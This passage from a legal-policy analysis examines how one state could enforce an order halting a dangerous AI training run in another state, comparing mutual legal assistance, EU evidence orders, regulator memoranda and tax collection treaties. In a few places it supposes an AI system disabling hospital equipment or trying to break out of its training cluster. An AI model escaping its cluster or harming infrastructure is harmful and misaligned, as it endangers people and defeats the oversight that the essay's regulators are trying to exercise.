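Fines may be too small to stop a rich company. If Anthropic had defied an order under the AI Kill Switch Act for as long as the June controls lasted, the maximum civil penalty would have been $360 million. A company that expected to earn billions from a new model might decide to pay. If defiance were a crime, directors could face prison sentences, which they could not pass on to shareholders, and engineers would have a stronger argument for refusing a manager who insisted on restarting a forbidden run.

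Sanders and Casar also want penalties because, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic promised to halt or delay development if their safeguards proved inadequate but have taken no meaningful steps to keep those promises. Cappelletti quotes a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a Google DeepMind engineer who support the bill. But the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, declined to endorse it and called for a more measured approach.

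Criminal penalties can also make a bad order more harmful. The June letter did not explain the danger, relied on untested legal authority and affected every user of two products. Congress has exempted export controls from much of the ordinary judicial review of agency decisions. Few executives would risk 20 years in prison to find out whether such an order was valid, so they might obey unlawful orders as readily as lawful ones. Reason objects that the Sanders–Casar penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. That objection is strongest where the banned trait is vague. A researcher may not know that a system can deceive people until after training it.

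A less obvious drawback of criminal penalties is that they could make AI incidents harder to investigate. After an incident, the agency needs engineers to explain quickly what the system did and where copies of it might be. If the engineers could face prosecution, their lawyers will probably tell them not to answer. In the United States, employees have a right to silence even though their company does not. In Europe, statements that a regulator compelled people to make may be unusable at a criminal trial. Britain's aviation investigators deal with a similar problem by keeping their inquiries separate from prosecutions, and an AI agency could do the same by limiting the use of safety information against the people who supplied it.

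These objections have less force against an offence of knowingly disobeying a specific order after a judge has reviewed it. The company would know exactly what it had to stop, and a government with weak evidence would have to defend it to the judge. Civil fines could apply during the review. For a cluster in A, waiting even a few days for a judge might be dangerous, so the legislature would need to create an emergency procedure. For a cluster in B, the wait does less harm than it seems, since A could not stop the machines itself and a reviewed order would give B's authorities a better reason to help.

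## How long requests take

Even if State B is willing to help and has every power it needs, it may not act until after the training run has finished. The usual estimate for a request is ten months. In 2019, the European Commission asked EU governments for permission to negotiate an agreement with the United States on electronic evidence, such as emails and account records. It said that getting such evidence through mutual legal assistance took ten months on average, and that the agreement would cut this to ten days (EUbusiness, *Mandate for the EU-U.S. cooperation on electronic evidence*, 2019).

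### The source of the ten-month figure

The Commission took the 10-month figure from *A New UK-US Data Sharing Agreement*, a 2016 Just Security post in which the law professor Jennifer Daskal gave no source for it. Woods (2015), in *Data Beyond Borders*, had attributed it to the President's Review Group, a panel that Barack Obama appointed after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. The panel wrote in December 2013 that requests "appear to average approximately 10 months", and that some took considerably longer. It did not explain how it arrived at that average.

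The European figure is therefore an American estimate from 2013 with no published method. It covers requests to the United States for emails and similar records, so it is a poor guide to how long Japan, for example, would take to seize a computing cluster.

Other estimates from the same period are similar. A Council of Europe committee found response times of 6 to 24 months in 2013 and 2014, according to *Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance*, by the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis. In Britain, the typical estimate for a request to the United States in 2015 was nine months. But Vazquez Maymir (2020), in *Anchoring the need to revise cross-border access to e-evidence*, doubts that the Commission had enough data to call the treaty system inefficient. The Commission admitted it had no precise count of requests. It relied heavily on an online survey that 76 officials, most of them police officers,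 answered in October 2017.

The most detailed American measurements are in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Criminal Division's Process for Incoming Mutual Legal Assistance Requests* (2021). They cover only the FBI's share of the work, which includes interviewing witnesses and carrying out search warrants for electronic data. A single request often contains several such tasks, which the auditors timed separately.

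| Source | What it covers | Average or range |
|---|---|---|
| Nyman Gibson Miralis, on the 2013–14 assessment | Requests between parties to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime | 6 to 24 months |
| President's Review Group, 2013 | Requests to the United States for emails and other records | About 10 months |
| DOJ Office of the Inspector General, before the FBI created a special unit in 2015 | Each task that the FBI carried out for a foreign state | 12 to 18 months |
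| DOJ Office of the Inspector General, December 2016 to May 2020 | The same | About 4 months |

The FBI had become faster, but a foreign prosecutor still had to wait for everyone else involved. There seems to be no official average from 2025 or 2026 for the United States, Britain or the Council of Europe's members, so requests could now take much more or much less than ten months.

### Where the time goes

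The first delay is in State A. Its agency has to persuade prosecutors to take the case, and the prosecutors have to learn what B's law requires, write up the facts, obtain approvals and order a translation. European authorities were still sending many requests by post or fax in 2018. A third protocol to the 1959 European Convention, in the text published by the UK government (2026), provides for electronic transmission, although each state may set conditions for accepting electronic requests.

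The request then joins a queue in B. The American central authority opened nearly 70% more incoming cases in the 2020 fiscal year than in 2014. It considered 120 to 150 cases a manageable load for one lawyer, but in April 2021, 27 of the 28 lawyers on its two teams for foreign requests had more than 150. Before it created those teams, its staff generally gave foreign requests lower priority than extraditions and America's own requests to other countries. Some foreign requests waited for years, and in 2013 Latvia's prosecutor general called a press conference to complain.

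B's lawyers often have to send questions back to A. Staff at the American office told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that even some of their most sophisticated foreign counterparts often had to supply more information at least once before a request met the legal standard. The main difficulty is showing probable cause for a search warrant. A request about an AI stop order would probably need more rounds of questions than usual, because B's lawyers would never have seen one before.

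Court approval adds another stage. At the time of the audit, lawyers on the American team for electronic evidence needed a supervisor's approval for every search warrant application and complained that this caused delays. After a judge issues a warrant, the service provider has to collect the data. FBI contractors then remove anything the warrant does not cover, which can take a long time if there is a lot of material or it is in a foreign language. A request to seize a cluster could avoid this filtering at first, but lawyers and judges would examine it much more closely than a request for emails.

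An appeal can take longer than all the other stages combined. The first Santa Fe request failed in the Swiss Federal Supreme Court ten months after the United States sent it, and Canadian courts were still dealing with Megaupload's servers after five years.

### Preserving data within days

The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, offers a much faster first step. Each party must have a contact point available at all hours. Before A has prepared a full request, its contact point can ask B's to have specific computer data preserved. B then has the data kept for at least 60 days, which gives A time to send the request. Once A has sent it, B must keep the data safe until B decides on the request.

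This channel also helps with dual criminality, which B generally cannot insist on at the preservation stage. A state that requires dual criminality for searches may reserve the right to refuse preservation when it expects the condition to fail later, but not for crimes that the convention itself defines, such as hacking. B may still refuse preservation in order to protect its essential interests. A must also have a criminal investigation, so a regulator with only a civil penalty can't use the channel.

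A preservation order could save the company's logs and a checkpoint from deletion, but the company could continue training. A doesn't receive the preserved data at this point, though it may get a small amount of traffic data. If B discovers that a provider in another country helped carry a communication, the convention requires B to disclose enough to identify that provider and the route. This could help A find out where the company has sent a copy of the model.

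The UN Convention against Cybercrime would create a similar contact network, but only three states have ratified it, according to Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026).

### Emergencies

The Budapest Convention's Second Additional Protocol has two emergency procedures, neither with a fixed deadline in hours. The first lets the contact points obtain stored data from a service provider without a formal request for mutual legal assistance. The second speeds up a formal request by letting the requesting state send it electronically and requiring the requested state to have somebody available around the clock to deal with it.

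The protocol defines an emergency as "a significant and imminent risk to the life or safety of any natural person". An AI system that was disabling a hospital's equipment would qualify. A training run that might produce a dangerous model in two months probably would not, because the risk has to be imminent. A could argue that the system might escape at any moment, but it would need evidence about this particular system, and that may be the evidence it is asking B to provide.

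The second procedure isn't limited to stored data, so it might help A get an urgent search or seizure. But it would not give B's police any power they lack under B's law, and the protocol as a whole concerns criminal investigations and electronic evidence. The procedure could speed up a seizure of servers but could not turn it into an order to stop training.

The protocol is also not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, according to the Council of Europe's *Japan becomes 2nd state to ratify the Second Additional Protocol*. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* page listed 52 signatories in autumn 2026 but only four ratifications, the latest by Costa Rica in April. The protocol cannot take effect until at least three months after the fifth.

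Governments can already treat an ordinary request as urgent. By 2018 the United States could usually answer emergency requests for electronic evidence within 24 hours, although many European investigators didn't know how to make one.

### European deadlines

If A and B are both in the EU, a European Investigation Order gives B 30 days to decide whether to carry out the request and another 90 to do so. A can ask for a shorter deadline if the case is urgent, but B only has to accommodate that as far as it can. The total of 120 days is much shorter than ten months but longer than many training runs. Europol's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2025) notes that neither these orders nor mutual legal assistance were originally designed for electronic evidence.

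Besides requesting data, A can use an investigation order to ask B to search the data centre and seize servers as evidence. Where practicable, B should decide within 24 hours whether to take a provisional measure to stop anyone from destroying, altering or moving evidence. A could argue that the company's storage machines need to be switched off because training constantly overwrites old files, but B's police would probably copy the files and let the machines run.

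The EU's e-evidence regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark, is faster. It lets a judge, or for some data a prosecutor, order a service provider in another EU country to hand over data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. An emergency again means an imminent threat to somebody's life, physical integrity or safety, which can arise from an attack on critical infrastructure. A separate order requires the provider to preserve data for 60 days, and A can extend this by 30.

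The regulation applies wherever the provider keeps the data. If a cloud company offers services in the EU, a prosecutor in an EU country could seek records from its cluster in the Gulf without asking the government there, although the company might object that local law forbids disclosure. The regulation covers data that providers store for their users, so it would be most useful against a company that rents computing power. A company that trains models on its own machines may not be covered.

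The offence must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, unless the order seeks only basic data about who holds an account. Authorities in the provider's country can also block some orders, including for lack of dual criminality. A provider that disobeys risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover. But the two orders can only require it to preserve data or hand it over, not to disconnect a customer.

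The United States has had a comparable system since 2018. Its CLOUD Act allows foreign authorities to request the content of communications directly from American providers if their government has an agreement with the United States, as Lawfare explains. Agreements with Britain and Australia are in force. These agreements can cover live interception as well as stored messages. Authorities could use them to find out what a company's managers are planning, but not to shut anything down.

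### Operation Endgame

Police can act in many countries at almost the same time if they have prepared together. In Operation Endgame, police took down or disrupted more than 100 servers in ten countries, including Germany, the Netherlands, Ukraine and the United States, between 27 and 29 May 2024. The servers controlled "droppers", programs that criminals use to install other malware on victims' computers. France, Germany and the Netherlands led the operation, and two EU agencies, Europol and Eurojust, coordinated it. In another round in November 2025, police took down or disrupted more than 1,000 servers.

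The final raids were fast because investigators had already identified the servers and shared their evidence, and each country's authorities had prepared measures under their own law. Europol held more than 50 coordination calls before the first round. At one call per working day, the calls alone would take more than ten weeks, and a 90-day training run that began with the first call would have less than three weeks left.

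The ten countries also agreed on what was criminal, since all are parties to the Budapest Convention, which requires them to punish hacking, interference with computers and the supply of tools for these crimes. Malware had victims in many of the countries involved, so their authorities had their own reasons to act. The people behind the servers were also unlikely to go to court, whereas an AI company would go there to defend a legitimate business.

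State A could prepare in the same way before any incident by agreeing with State B on a template request, having it translated and finding out which judge would deal with it. Prosecutors would then only have to add the facts. This could save weeks, but it would not help if State B considered the training lawful.

### A 90-day training run

Suppose the training run lasts 90 days. A's agency issues its stop order on day 30, and the company refuses at once. If defying the order is a crime in A, prosecutors might send a request to B on day 40, which would be quick for a new kind of case. If B takes ten months, or about 300 days, to answer, the reply arrives around day 340, when the company has had the finished model for about 250 days.

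Help must arrive within 50 days of the request to stop the run before it ends, and within five days to prevent half of the training. The table compares the faster channels, assuming that B accepts the request and, for the European channels, that both states are in the EU.

| Channel | Time from the request | Day of arrival | Effect on the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | About 300 days | 340 | None; the run ended on day 90 |
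| European Investigation Order, at its full time limits | 120 days | 160 | None; the run ended on day 90 |
| European production order | 10 days | 50 | None, but A has data while the run continues |
| Preservation through the contact network | Perhaps a day or two; no fixed limit | 41 or 42 | None, but the data survives |
| Emergency European production order | 8 hours | 40 | None, but A has data almost immediately |
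| EU freezing order, in urgent cases | Up to 4 days | 44 | Could prevent the last 46 days if police take the machines into custody |

The fastest way to obtain data is hundreds of times quicker than an ordinary request, but the training run still ends on day 90. Only the last channel could affect the machines directly, and only if the offence allows confiscation and B accepts that freezing a cluster means switching it off.

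No comparable deadline for a seizure applies outside the EU. Canada took about a month to seize Megaupload's servers. At that speed, police would reach the data centre around day 70, with 20 days of training left. They might prevent the last and perhaps most important part of the run, but the company could resume training elsewhere from a checkpoint.

Information may still arrive in time to help stop the system in another way. Logs that A receives on day 50 could show that the system has tried to break out of the cluster. A could pass the logs to B's AI regulator or police, or ask the data centre's owner to suspend the company's account. Payment records could identify a second cluster before the company moves there.

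Evidence that arrives after day 90 can help A prosecute the directors and trace the model's revenue. It may also help A stop use of the finished model, since companies often sell access to a model for a year or more. If the company starts selling access on day 100, an answer on day 340 would come after eight months of use, but it could still lead to action against the servers that run the model.

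## Assistance between regulators when no crime is alleged

State A's agency may not need prosecutors, because regulators in many fields have agreed to help each other with civil and administrative cases. Lawyers call this administrative assistance. It doesn't depend on whether the matter is criminal or, often, on whether State B forbids the same conduct. An agency can also ask for it before anyone has defied an order.

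### The securities memoranda

Securities regulators began signing agreements with one another in the 1980s, partly because cases like Santa Fe had shown how hard it was to get foreign bank records. In 2002 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) created a single memorandum that regulators everywhere could join. Signatories agree to share what is in their files, obtain bank and brokerage records, find out who really owns an account, and take statements. The regulator that receives the material may use it in civil and administrative cases and pass it to criminal authorities.

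IOSCO admits a regulator to the memorandum only after checking that its country's law gives it the necessary powers. According to the SEC's *International Enforcement Assistance*, this has given countries whose regulators lack those powers a reason to legislate. The memorandum had 131 signatories in February 2026, according to IOSCO's *2026 Work Program*. Signatories exchanged information 6,359 times in 2024, compared with 526 times in 2006 (IOSCO's *Annual Report*). IOSCO counts exchanges rather than requests, so the figures don't show how many requests regulators made or refused, but they do show that regulators use the memorandum routinely.

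IOSCO's *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2016) adds further kinds of help:

- audit papers
- compelling a person to attend an interview, though not to answer questions
- freezing assets, or explaining how the other regulator could get them frozen
- subscriber records from internet providers
- telephone records

A regulator that can't obtain the internet and telephone records may still join the EMMOU on more limited terms. About 30 regulators had signed by December 2025, according to the list in *IOSCO EMMOU*, published by Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC. They include regulators in Hong Kong, Singapore and the financial zones of Abu Dhabi and Dubai. American securities regulators therefore have an agreed procedure for requesting help in these places, which American prosecutors lack.

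The enhanced memorandum would solve A's problem with dual criminality if it covered AI. B's regulator could not refuse a request merely because the conduct would be lawful in B. A's regulator could make an urgent request orally, and B's regulator would have to acknowledge any request within seven working days. But the memorandum sets no deadline for providing help, and B could refuse on grounds of "public or national interest", which is at least as broad as the essential interests clause in a treaty.

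The memorandum also creates no legal obligations, so a regulator that refuses to help without good reason doesn't violate a treaty. IOSCO can, however, remove a signatory that has become less willing or able to help. The system works mainly because every regulator expects to need help itself. With AI, regulators may not all expect this, because a few countries host most of the large clusters.

Freezing assets is the closest the memorandum comes to stopping anything, and it provides for a freeze only "where permissible". IOSCO's *EMMoU Frequently Asked Questions* states that a signatory need not be able to freeze assets for another regulator. If it can't, it only has to explain its country's law and how someone might seek a freeze there.

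A's AI agency couldn't use either memorandum, because both cover only securities and derivatives law. Under the enhanced version, securities regulators also promise help that it doesn't list, but only within their powers, which don't extend to training runs.

A's securities regulator might have its own case if the company had raised money without telling investors about the stop order. It could then ask its counterpart in B for records of the company's payments to the data centre. It would probably need B's written consent before A's AI agency could use those records to enforce the order, because the memorandum allows use without consent only for purposes related to the original request.

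### The American statute

The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may investigate on behalf of a foreign securities regulator under section 78u(a)(2) of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in 1988. The foreign regulator must state that it is investigating a possible breach of its own securities rules, but the conduct need not breach American law.

When the SEC decides whether to help a foreign regulator, it must consider whether that regulator has agreed to help in return and whether helping would harm the American public interest. If it agrees, it can demand documents and testimony from anyone in the United States, including companies it doesn't regulate, and a court can enforce the demand.

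The same section lets the SEC ask a court for an injunction, but only against breaches of American securities law and of the rules of bodies such as American stock exchanges. Congress therefore removed the requirement that conduct break both countries' rules before the SEC can gather evidence, but not before it can have the conduct stopped. A foreign regulator that wants a scheme in the United States stopped has to persuade the SEC that the scheme also breaks American rules, and the SEC would then bring its own case.

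B could pass a similar law for AI, letting its AI agency demand power records and job logs from the data centre when A's agency was investigating a breach of A's law, even if B permitted the training. A could then get most of the evidence it could get from a criminal request, without waiting for a crime. But the law would give B's agency no new power to halt the run.

### Collecting another state's taxes

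Tax authorities can do more than exchange information. Under the Council of Europe's *Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters* (1988), amended in 2010, one state can ask another to collect its unpaid taxes. The requested state must take the necessary steps to recover them "as if they were its own tax claims". It can use its own powers to seize money or property, although it did not impose the tax.

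The convention protects the taxpayer by separating two kinds of dispute. If the company says it doesn't owe the tax, it has to sue in A, and B suspends collection until A's courts decide. If it objects to how B is collecting the money, it sues in B. While the company contests the claim, B must still take protective measures, such as freezing an account, if A asks for them. If a taxpayer doesn't live in A, B generally waits to collect until that taxpayer can no longer contest the debt.

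The convention has many exceptions. The state asked for help doesn't have to act against its own law or public policy, reveal trade secrets, or help with a tax that it considers contrary to generally accepted principles. The requesting state must normally have tried all reasonable measures at home first. A state can also opt out of collecting foreign taxes. Argentina did so in 2012 (Law Insider's *Jaargang 2013 Nr. 113* (2013)), and the United States has also opted out. A state can opt out after joining, and the change takes effect about three months later.

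A penalty for defying a stop order isn't a tax, so the convention doesn't cover it. Because the convention extends to "any other taxes", A might instead impose a huge tax on forbidden training. B would probably refuse to collect it, on the ground that it was really a punishment. Even if B collected it, a rich company could pay and carry on training.

### An order to stop, on request

*Regulation (EU) 2017/2394* lets a consumer protection authority in one EU member state ask its counterpart in another to make a company there stop breaking EU consumer law. The authority can do this when the infringement, such as misleading customers, harms or is likely to harm consumers in the requesting authority's state.

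B's authority must then take "all necessary and proportionate enforcement measures". It chooses the measures and has six months to take them, unless it gives specific reasons for needing longer. If A requests only information, the limit is normally 30 days.

The regulation also requires every member state to give its authorities the power, directly or through a court, to inspect premises, take interim measures, order a company in writing to stop, and fine it if it disobeys. If nothing else would work and consumers face serious harm, the authorities can have a hosting provider block access to a website or app.

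These powers could sometimes affect an AI system. If a chatbot based in B was deceiving consumers in A about its price, A could ask B's authority to stop the deception and, in an extreme case, to have the app taken offline. A dangerous training run, however, has no customers and may not break any consumer law. The regulation covers only the EU laws on its list, and no amendment up to September 2025 added the AI Act.

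### Why shared law matters

The consumer network is the only one of these arrangements that rests on shared substantive law and a shared court.

| | IOSCO's enhanced memorandum | Tax convention | EU consumer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a legal duty to help? | No | Yes, but a state can opt out of collection | Yes |
| Do the states share the law that the company broke? | No | No | Yes |
| Do they share a court? | No | No | Yes, the EU's Court of Justice |
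| What is the strongest help? | Records, compelled attendance and, in some countries, a freeze | Collecting the debt | Making the company stop |
| Is there a deadline for it? | No | No | Six months, or longer for specific reasons |

When B's consumer authority orders a company to stop a practice whose victims are in another country, it is enforcing law that also applies in B, so it can judge for itself whether the company broke that law. If the two authorities interpret a rule differently, a national court can ask the Court of Justice what the rule means. B doesn't have to accept a policy that its own legislature rejected, as it would if it enforced A's stop order.

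The tax convention shows that states sometimes use coercive powers on each other's behalf even when their underlying laws differ. But if a tax debt is collected by mistake, the requesting state can repay it. A company can't recover the weeks it loses if its training run is stopped by mistake, and a competitor may overtake it in the meantime. Each government also has its own reason to help others collect taxes, because they all lose revenue when people move money abroad.

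### What AI and data regulators have experienced

Data protection authorities have already tried to enforce orders against foreign AI companies. In 2022 Italy's Garante fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI €20 million and ordered it to delete the data it had collected in Italy. Guido Scorza, one of the Garante's commissioners, told a conference in 2025 that Clearview had never responded, paid the fine or deleted the data. He blamed the lack of an international convention for enforcing Italian decisions in the United States (IAPP (2025)).

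The Garante had a similar problem with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that stores its data in China. The company behind it said the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) didn't apply to it. The Garante blocked the service in Italy in early 2025 after an initial investigation, but Scorza said there was little more it could do. A would be in roughly the same position if B didn't help. It could cut off users on its own territory, but the company could keep running and improving its model abroad.

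An enforcement treaty would not remove every delay, because companies can still cause long delays by challenging decisions in court. IAPP mentions a 2024 report in the *Irish Independent* that Ireland's data protection authority had collected only a small fraction of the fines it had imposed over five years. Distance wasn't the main obstacle there, since many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

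Other regulators at the conference were more hopeful about cooperation, though of a looser kind. Iagê Zendron Miola, the director of Brazil's data protection authority, saw common ground in rules that depend on a system's level of risk, and suggested that AI regulators learn from cooperation in competition and data protection law. Jamin Tan of Singapore's media and technology regulator pointed to a common vocabulary for qualities such as robustness and transparency, and to joint tests of language models with Japan. Shared terms and tests could help regulators understand each other's evidence, but two countries that both want robust systems may still disagree about whether to stop a particular training run.

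Agreements between AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, have mostly been about research. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together and share what they learned, and an international network of institutes followed that November. Neither arrangement obliges one country to enforce another's orders. Most of these institutes can't give binding orders even at home, so they could supply evidence for a stop order but could not enforce it. More recent agreements may go further.

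The EU comes closer, because its AI Act applies the EU's general market surveillance rules to AI systems, and those rules let an authority in one member state ask its counterpart in another to end a breach. Like the consumer network, this arrangement depends on shared law and a shared court. But the Act generally exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, so it would not ordinarily help A stop a training run in B.

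### What an agreement on stop orders would need

A and B could borrow most of an agreement from these models:

- **A common rule.** Both states would have to define which training runs are unlawful, or when an agency may halt one, as the EU does for consumer law.
- **Matching powers.** Each state would need an agency that can order a temporary halt and punish disobedience. The states could check each other's laws before the agreement took effect, as IOSCO does.
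- **A duty to act.** B's agency would have to use its powers when A asked, rather than merely being allowed to.
- **Protection during a dispute.** B could order a temporary halt while the company challenged A's decision in A's courts. The tax convention protects contested debts in much the same way.
- **Access to records.** B's agency would have to be able to inspect the cluster and share what it found in confidence. An exception for trade secrets, like the one in the tax convention, would exclude much of the useful evidence about a model.

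The deadline would have to be much shorter than in the consumer network. If A's agency issued its order on day 30 of a 90-day training run and asked for help the same day, a six-month deadline would give B until about day 210. With a five-day deadline, B's agency would stop the run by day 35, if it could act before a full court hearing.

The grounds for refusal would probably be the hardest subject to negotiate. The IOSCO memorandum and the American statute both let regulators put the national interest first, and the tax convention has a public policy exception. B would want a similar exception for AI. If that exception let B protect its industry, little of the duty to help would remain, and the same is true of the essential interests clause in a treaty. Letting B withdraw from the duty after a request arrived would be just as damaging.

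B might more readily accept an agreement that covers only information, as the first IOSCO memorandum does. A's agency would learn what was happening in the cluster and could try to persuade B's agency to act under B's law. States could add stronger powers later, but this took securities regulators a long time. They had cooperated under their memorandum for fourteen years before the enhanced version mentioned freezing assets, and even then they didn't make freezing compulsory.
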